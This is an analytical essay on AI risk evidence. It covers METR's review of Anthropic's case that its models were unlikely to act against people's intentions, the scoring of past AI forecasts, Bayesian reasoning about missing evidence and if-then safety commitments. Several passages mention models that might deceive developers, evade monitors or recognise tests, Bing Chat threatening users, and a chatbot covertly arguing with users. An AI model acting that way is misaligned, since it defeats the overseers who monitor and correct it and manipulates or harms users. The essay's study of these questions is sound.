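Developers have to decide what to do with their current models while these arguments continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It gives three main reasons: the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive bad tendencies that Anthropic has failed to notice, and if they did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst results.

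Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

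The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A conclusion that depends on limited ability has an expiry date, as a simple formula shows:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is able to cause one × chance that it tries, if able × chance that nobody stops it, if it tries

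Suppose the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe is 1%. The total risk can then be no higher than 1%, even if we know nothing about the other two terms. If the chance for a later model is 60%, and we still know nothing about the other two terms, the risk could be anything up to 60%. Showing that it is still below 1% would require good evidence that the other two terms multiply to less than about 1.7%.

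The later model may be safe, but the old reason for thinking so no longer applies. The new reason has to come from evidence about the model's tendencies and the safeguards around it, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence inadequate. Good behaviour by earlier models is limited evidence, because the behaviour of a model that could not have succeeded in deceiving its developers does not show what it would do if it could. This is the sound part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about testing AI while it is weak.

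This has already begun to affect the ratings. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and reached a similar conclusion, again partly because of the models' limited abilities. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

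Such a finding probably holds for less time than it used to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a margin of safety that would have lasted a year would last about six months. Anthropic's own report also lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as the models grow.

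A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research itself and shows how narrow the margin may be. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is newer than any model these reviews covered, and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating but disputed Anthropic's conclusion about AI research.

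A developer that argues its model is safe because its abilities are limited could say in advance which test result would invalidate that argument. For example, it might commit to withdrawing its "low" risk rating once a model can complete a day's unauthorised work without its monitors noticing. Someone would then have to run that test on every new model, including those the company uses only internally, and allow for models that recognise when they are being tested. Even then, the rating might not change in time. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

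## Comparing past claims with what happened

Some claims that nobody could test at first are now old enough to check. Their record gives a rough idea of how far to trust a similar claim today, as long as whoever compiles it doesn't pick the examples to suit a conclusion.

### Scoring an old claim

Starting from the outcomes when collecting past claims almost guarantees a biased list, because people remember the failed predictions that support their own views. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated, for example, will remember the warnings that failed. It is fairer to choose a source first, such as every claim about AI in a year of parliamentary hearings, and to copy down the exact words and dates before looking up what happened. The list should include reassurances such as "this will make no difference", since they are predictions too.

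The scorer then decides what would count as each claim coming true, and by when. If the harm hasn't happened, the claim was wrong if its deadline has passed, and is marked "not yet" if the deadline is still ahead. Many claims have no deadline, so their defenders can always answer "not yet", but they should still become somewhat less confident as time passes without the harm. Suppose someone thinks a harm has a 60% chance of occurring within ten years, with each year equally likely. After five years without it, the chance that it will occur in the remaining five is 43%.

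A claim that comes with a probability can get a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a confident mistake scores much worse than an uncertain forecast. But few claims about AI include a probability, so scorers have to judge most of them in words.

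The scorer should also note what evidence people had at the time, because luck can affect whether a forecast comes true, so the outcome by itself doesn't show whether the forecast was sensible.

### Fakes that would overwhelm elections

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version over concerns about misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the possible misuses. The evidence was hand-picked samples. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

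OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" GPT-2 being used for political misinformation, but it gave no date and admitted that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model. It then released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article on the release, OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions available by then, and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. OpenAI released the full model that November. People often cite the warning as a failed prediction. The worry about GPT-2 itself was mistaken, as far as anyone could tell, but OpenAI had never expressed it with much confidence.

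In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying them. Many countries held elections that year. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in those elections. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters.

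Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. The best-known fake was a recorded phone call in President Biden's voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact reports that the man who made it spent 20 minutes and $1. Hiring a voice impersonator would have cost more, but not enough to stop a political consultant. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the 2024 American election, found fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

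Kapoor and Narayanan had an interest in the answer because they were checking their own forecast. They had argued that AI would not bring a flood of effective misinformation, because the hard part is getting false content in front of people who will believe it, and AI only makes the content cheaper to produce. Their data have gaps, since the database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and a count of fakes doesn't measure their effect on votes. The cost comparison also works better for one fake than for many, because 10,000 different fakes made without AI at $300 each would cost $3 million.

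Other collections give different proportions because their compilers chose cases by different rules. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in their database were deceptive. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which set out to collect disinformation, found that 58 of its 112 entries misrepresented prominent politicians. Neither proportion measures how often voters see such material.

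The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns had better models and spent far more. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* puts spending on AI-generated political ads at more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Part of that increase may come from searching more closely for these ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, whose researchers track them, described the total in its earlier count, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), as an undercount. It had relied partly on news reports and AI disclaimers to find the ads.

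More than 90% of the money spent on AI ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, when effective AI ads should have produced a late swing toward Republicans. That makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Without the AI ads, Republicans might have lost by more, and they would probably have spent the money on ordinary ads. The foreign campaigns that researchers identified also had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles.

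On this evidence, the claim that AI fakes would overwhelm elections was wrong about 2024 and 2026. Some strategists now say this is still to come. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser predicts that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI ads from others. His prediction has a date, but it is about how the ads look and could come true without changing any votes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher, told CNA that the bigger danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results don't measure. He may be right, but that is a different claim, and testing it would require its own measure and deadline.

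### Attackers with better tools

In December 2023, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers from Stanford and Princeton, reviewed the evidence that open-weight models added to various risks. The researchers accepted that models could make cyberattacks faster and better, but expected defences to improve too. Google had already shown that models could help find flaws in open-source software. The researchers also thought that convincing scam emails would matter less than people feared, because the damage usually comes from attached malware, which browsers and operating systems try to block. A blog post about the review, AI Snake Oil's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, called the evidence for cybersecurity risks "overstated".

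The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more worried, and judged in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The agency publishes the range of probabilities that each such phrase stands for, which makes its forecasts unusually easy to score. In May 2025, it added that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

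On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This closely matches the 2025 forecast, including how the attacks would work. But the NCSC made both the forecast and the observation, and "a marked rise" does not specify the size of the increase.

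The agency's annual figures are little help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives 204 incidents of national significance in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the following year. The drop from 204 to 80 may reflect different definitions, since in The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the head of the NCSC describes a fairly steady rate of four a week, which would be about 200 a year. All three years also ended before the rise began in September.

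Numbers from Japan do cover the right months. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the count doesn't distinguish them from the others.

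TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which relays a Reuters report from December, describes security firms overwhelmed with requests for help. When one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, the attackers told it to wait until they had capacity.

A more specific fear did not come true, at least at first. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people expected attackers using AI to strike before website owners could install the fixes. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. This may be partly because the BBC and others had temporarily limited access to their sites, and five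 days is a short time in which to test the prediction.

The 2023 judgement by Bommasani and colleagues was mainly about the evidence available then, so it may have been correct at the time despite the later rise in attacks. It would have been wrong by autumn 2026 if read as a forecast that attackers would gain little from AI. The NCSC's 2025 forecast looks right so far. Its 2024 forecast is harder to score. Serious incidents rose during the two years it covered, but the totals don't show how much of that was due to AI, and the marked rise came after those two years.

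### Models that out-persuade people

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He was extrapolating, since early systems had been no more persuasive than people on average. For a while, the opposite view had better support. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with standard political campaigning and did not find them more persuasive.

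Less than a year later, however, three of the same researchers reported that newer models outperformed standard campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who were unusually good at persuasion. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

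| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The AI's main advantage seems to have been how many checkable factual claims it made, about 37 in each conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

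So people who predicted that models would beat human persuaders in text conversations were right. Whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on what that last term means, and Altman did not define it.

Some people also expected this ability to change politics, but the evidence for that is much weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

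The experiment had also guaranteed that people would encounter the AI's arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

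Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Their result is persuasive for a chatbot that addresses one subject only when it comes up, but less reassuring about a chatbot that raises the subject itself or slants its answers on many subjects for hundreds of millions of users.

Campaigns have also struggled to get people to listen. Tadepalli cites one that used AI to text voters in 2026 and got replies from 1.7% of them. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in the British experiment, the average opinion among all the voters texted would have moved by only about 0.2 points.

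### Sexual images made without consent

The warning that people would use image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent came true so early that it hardly counts as a forecast. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017. By the time powerful open image models appeared in 2022, predicting this misuse only meant assuming that people would keep doing it with an easier tool.

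In December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the harm had already happened. They said open models had made it substantially easier to create such images, including images of child sexual abuse, and that safeguards on closed models were relatively more effective. AI Snake Oil described the number of images as vast and noted that CivitAI, a website for sharing image models, had let users offer rewards for models that produced pornography of particular people.

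These were mostly the same researchers who thought the evidence on hacking was overstated, and two of them also doubted the warnings about elections, so sorting experts into pessimists and optimists would have been misleading.

The evidence establishes that the harm is real and widespread, but "vast" doesn't specify how many victims there are. A prediction that image models would double that number, for example, would therefore be much harder to score.

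### What separated the good predictions from the bad ones

The claim about sexual images required the fewest steps between making the content and causing harm. The harm occurs once someone makes such an image of a real person and shares it. A political fake changes an election result only if it reaches voters, convinces them and changes enough votes in a close contest. The persuasion claim was right about what models could do but much less accurate about elections, where the same additional steps are needed.

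Cost also explains some of the difference, but its effect depended on who was paying. People could make both political fakes and sexual images without AI, so "Photoshop can already do that" was true of both. It was a good argument about elections, because a campaign could easily afford a few hundred dollars and had to compete for attention whatever it spent. But it was a bad argument about sexual images, because many of the people who wanted them didn't need a large audience and had lacked only the skill and money to make them before AI lowered the cost.

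The NCSC's account suggests that many cyberattackers were short of time and labour, as the 2025 espionage campaign had also indicated. A model that only exploits known flaws could therefore help them, though it would add little for attackers who were short of unknown flaws. The 2023 review concentrated on finding flaws and on the text of scam emails, so it paid less attention to how a model could save attackers time and labour, which later mattered.

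A reasonable warning may not come true because defenders prevent the harm. The authorities imposed heavy penalties over the Biden call, and the developers of PHP released fixes before attackers had used the flaws widely. But a defence protects only those who use it, and the attacks in autumn 2026 succeeded against organisations that had not fixed familiar weaknesses. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images have no comparable fix to install.

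The reassurances that depended on models being weak failed first, within a year for persuasion and within three years for hacking. The argument that misinformation is limited by people's attention has held through two American elections with very different models, perhaps because better models don't give voters more time to listen. It could still fail if people start getting most of their political news from chatbots.

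All of these explanations came after the outcomes, which makes them easy to fit. A worthless explanation with a 50% chance of matching each outcome would match all four about 6% of the time. With four such explanations (distance, cost, defence and time), the chance that at least one matches every outcome would be about 23%, and it would rise with each explanation added.

Four cases are also too few to show how often warnings come true in general. Even if half of all such warnings were correct, four out of four would fail about one time in 16, so that result would not be very surprising. These four are also not a random sample. They are famous, people could observe the results within a few years, and none involves a single event that kills millions. The laboratory trials with novices are too recent to add a biological case with a known outcome. The chatbot lawsuits concern a harm that few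 people predicted, so it would not appear on a list of old predictions.

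## Deciding what missing evidence means and when to act without it

If a claim makes an observation likely, failing to make that observation counts against the claim, and it counts more the likelier the observation was. So the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) applies to the risks of AI, is wrong as a general rule. If a year passes without any known biological attack in which someone used a language model, people who doubt the danger will count that year in their favour, and people who fear it may reply with this saying. How much the year counts against the danger depends on how likely a known attack would have been if the danger were real.

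### How far silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of the observation if it is false)

Suppose someone is 30% confident that a particular model makes novices much more likely to succeed at making a virus. (All numbers here are illustrative.) Even if the claim is true, there may be only a 5% chance of a known attack within a year, because few people want to carry one out and most of those would fail at some other step. If the claim is false, assume there would be no such attack. A year without a known attack is then 95% likely if the claim is true and 100% likely if it is false, so it is only weak evidence against the claim.

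A trial can tell them apart much better. The table compares the quiet year with null results from a strong trial, which has a 95% chance of detecting the effect, and a weak one, which has a 30% chance. Both trials have a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year without a known attack | 95% | 100% | 29% |
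| Null result from the weak trial | 70% | 95% | 24% |
| Null result from the strong trial | 5% | 95% | 2% |

About 57 quiet years would lower the belief as much as the strong trial does. The weak trial resembles the one by Hong and colleagues, which had about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

The 2% applies only to the model, the tasks and the kind of people in the trial. It doesn't cover trained biologists, or tasks at a computer, where Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices. It also doesn't cover newer models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025. Suppose a new model comes out, and there is a 25% chance that it differs enough to make the old trial irrelevant. The belief should then rise from 2% to about 9% (three-quarters of 2% plus a quarter of the original 30%).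 It should rise further if the new model is so capable that 30% would have been too low a starting point.

The same reasoning applies when testers look for dangerous behaviour in a model and find none. Bengio and colleagues warn that this does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Before taking comfort from a failed search, it helps to know how often the same testers would have found a fault if there was one. One way to estimate this is to plant some faults and count how many they catch.

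### Why evidence can be missing when the harm is real

There are at least five reasons why a real harm might leave little public evidence.

- The harm is rare. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, count that good record among the reasons why engineers neglected safety warnings. But a shuttle with a 5% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 63% of the time.
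- The harm is delayed. If children who rely on chatbots for schoolwork learn to reason less well, this may not become clear until they are adults.
- Victims don't report it. Someone whom a blackmailer threatens with a fake sexual image has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues consider such abuse well documented but found little systematic data on how common it is.
- The evidence is too dangerous to publish. A biologist who gets a model to produce a working method for making a virus more lethal can't prove it in public without giving away the method.
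- A company holds the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it.

Someone whose claim is false can use the same excuses, so anyone who relies on one should suggest another way to check the claim. A government institute can read the biologist's transcript without publishing it. An anonymous survey can reach victims who would not go to the police. Outside reviewers can read what a company has withheld, as METR's did at Anthropic. If the harm is rare, researchers can test the steps that would have to come before it. If these checks find nothing and the person making the claim keeps offering new reasons for the missing evidence, confidence in the claim should fall.

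### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but collecting and assessing evidence about their effects takes time. Bengio and colleagues argue that this leaves policymakers with two bad options. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do nothing or cause harm, and that can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people remain exposed to the risk.

Evidence is scarce partly because tests done before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Developers also know things about their models that nobody else does. Outsiders can't just build a similar model and study it, since the cost of training a leading one has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and could pass $1 billion by 2027. Models also improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Even good evidence may not lead to action, because a company that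 delays a release to fix a problem can lose customers to one that doesn't.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they leave the dilemma open. A rough way to approach a particular decision is to compare costs. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the precaution

Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the expected damage. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.2% a year. In the earlier example, that chance is the probability we assign to the claim, multiplied by 5%. It is about 1.4% after the quiet year, so the precaution is well worth its cost. It falls to about 0.1% after the strong trial, which is too low to justify the precaution, then rises to almost 0.5% after the new model comes out, which is high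 enough again.

If the damage would be $1 trillion, however, the break-even chance falls to 0.02%, and the precaution is worthwhile even after the strong trial.

The cost of the precaution matters just as much. An equally effective precaution that cost $1 million a year would be worthwhile at a hundredth of the probability, so it makes little sense to require the same amount of evidence for every kind of rule.

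### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. He wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. But he also said, according to Transformer, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. Both statements can be right only if some evidence short of a catastrophe is enough to justify acting, and people disagree about what that evidence is.

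Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can prolong the neglect of some risks. The evidence that reaches policymakers is biased because researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose. Companies also pay for much of the research. Hiscott cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. A policymaker who acts only on strong evidence will therefore neglect risks that few people study, and evidence of those risks may never appear if no rule requires companies to disclose more.

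Casper and colleagues also compare a statement from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 with statements from two earlier disputes. In 1965, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print the three statements together with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

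The exercise is effective, but tobacco is an imperfect precedent. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Much of the evidence about AI and biological attacks does not exist yet. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. A list of warnings that came true can't show how often such warnings are right. But Casper and colleagues' main argument is about how evidence gets produced, and it would hold without the precedents.

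Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

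They propose 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, let outsiders assess the risks and report serious incidents. They would also have to keep records of risks, which courts could compare with those of other developers. Without such a requirement, a company has a reason not to write down a danger, and lawyers advise companies not to, because the document could help someone sue.

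*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that policies that commit a government to a great deal should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues object that its proposals were vague and that five of its authors did not disclose company ties in the article. The second objection is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

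Bommasani and co-authors made a fuller case in 2025, and this time disclosed company ties. They argue that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype, and that measuring what AI adds to existing tools shows where to intervene. The best place may be outside AI. Stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials, for example, would also hinder attackers who don't use a model. They do not insist on observed harm, and point out that health policy relies mostly on trials and observational data, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to prevent action.

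Both groups want governments to make companies produce and share evidence before anyone has proved that a model causes harm. Bommasani and co-authors call for testing before release, more public information about safety practices and monitoring of harm afterwards. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who can lose access to a model or face legal action for testing its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers widely agree, also supports reporting requirements that generate evidence.

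Researchers still disagree about which developers the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend a rough cut-off based on the money or computing power used to develop a model, since a mistake would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and co-authors warn against relying entirely on such measures, because spending and computing power are poor indicators of risk. A rough cut-off seems acceptable for deciding who has to fill in a form, but not for deciding which models to ban.

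Neither group specifies how much evidence would justify blocking a release.

### Commitments triggered by a result

Developers and governments can settle that question before the evidence arrives by making if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain protections in place if a model shows a certain capability. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer should release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft.

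People who disagree about whether models will ever become that capable can still agree on such a rule. If the capability never appears, the rule will have required only a plan and regular tests.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain commitments like this. The commitments were also meant to pressure the companies themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explains that a company that can't train its next model until certain protections are ready should have a strong reason to build them.

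That pressure depends on the company keeping its promise when doing so becomes hard. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

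GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with honesty, but objects that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

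People also need to be able to tell when a trigger has been crossed, and Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed one. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that uncertainty about where a threshold lies makes it harder for several parties to take precautions together, and cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. It recommends that developers publish both their triggers and how they will use test results to make decisions.

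The wording of the trigger for adding protections determines which mistakes are more likely. A trigger that requires tests to show that the model can help a novice will miss some dangerous models. Requiring only that tests cannot rule this out will catch more of them, but also many harmless ones. In 2025, several companies added protections because tests could not rule out that their models could help a novice.

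Transformer described three views on enforcement. Companies could make these commitments voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred the second because researchers did not yet know enough to put particular triggers into law. Anthropic's reversal strengthens the case for some legal requirement, since a law that covered every competitor would remove the reason its executive gave for the reversal.

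Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30 November proposal for industry-wide thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Until someone fills those gaps, the proposal has no trigger that outsiders could check.

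OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. A company may therefore stop without a binding rule, but one pause doesn't show that OpenAI would stop again or that its rivals would.

### Preparing before the result arrives

A trigger achieves little if the safeguards take months to build after the test result. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, advises companies to ask separately when they need to start developing safeguards and when those safeguards need to work reliably. Filters that detect dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Companies that start early can also use customer feedback to improve their filters.

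Imperfect filters block useful work. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests may come from people trying to develop vaccines. Wrongly blocking only 0.1% would cut the harmless blocks to about 1,000, which is a good reason to test filters before they are urgently needed. A company can also run a new filter at first without blocking anything, and record what it would have blocked.

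Trials can also take too long to fit before a release. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the laboratory trial alone lasted eight weeks. Righetti therefore suggests running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check what results on the quicker benchmarks mean. Companies would still run the benchmarks on each new model between trials.

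Two trials a year at the price of the first would cost $3.8 million, which large AI companies could easily share. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Repeated trials would also produce occasional false alarms. If models gave no help and each trial had a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that they did, ten trials over five years would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible response to a positive result would be to tighten safeguards temporarily and repeat the trial, because the chance of two false alarms in a row would be only 1 in 400.

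Twice-yearly trials can also miss a dangerous model released just after a trial ends. Righetti accepts that risk only if misuse is unlikely before the next trial and the company can still tighten the model's safeguards.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

A company that releases an open-weight model can't tighten its safeguards later, so the same evidence supports a weaker case for release than it would if the company kept control of the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a year. If the company keeps control of the model and would find and fix the problem after six months, the expected harm is $25 million. If people can download the model and keep using it for ten years, the expected harm is $500 million. To bring that down to $25 million, the chance that the model is dangerous would have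 to be 0.25%.

The true difference may be smaller, because people may move on to better models within ten years or already have an equally dangerous one. Also, a company that keeps control of a model still can't undo an attack that happens before it notices the problem.

Requiring stricter proof also has drawbacks. Researchers and organisations with little money rely on open models, and outsiders use them to study how capable models behave, so a rule that kept such models private could reduce the supply of evidence about AI risks. One compromise is a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service for several months, watches for misuse, and publishes the parameters only if it finds nothing serious. This delays the benefits of openness, and how reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the developer was to notice a problem.

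Rules, too, can be hard to reverse, as Bengio and colleagues' concern about entrenched measures implies. A government that acts on little evidence could give a restriction an end date, so that it lapses unless later evidence supports it. But companies may then wait for the rule to expire instead of complying properly.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

When evidence is thin, the outcome may depend on who has to prove their case. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. On that evidence, a regulator would have allowed the models if critics had to prove them dangerous, but stopped them if Anthropic had to rule out the danger.

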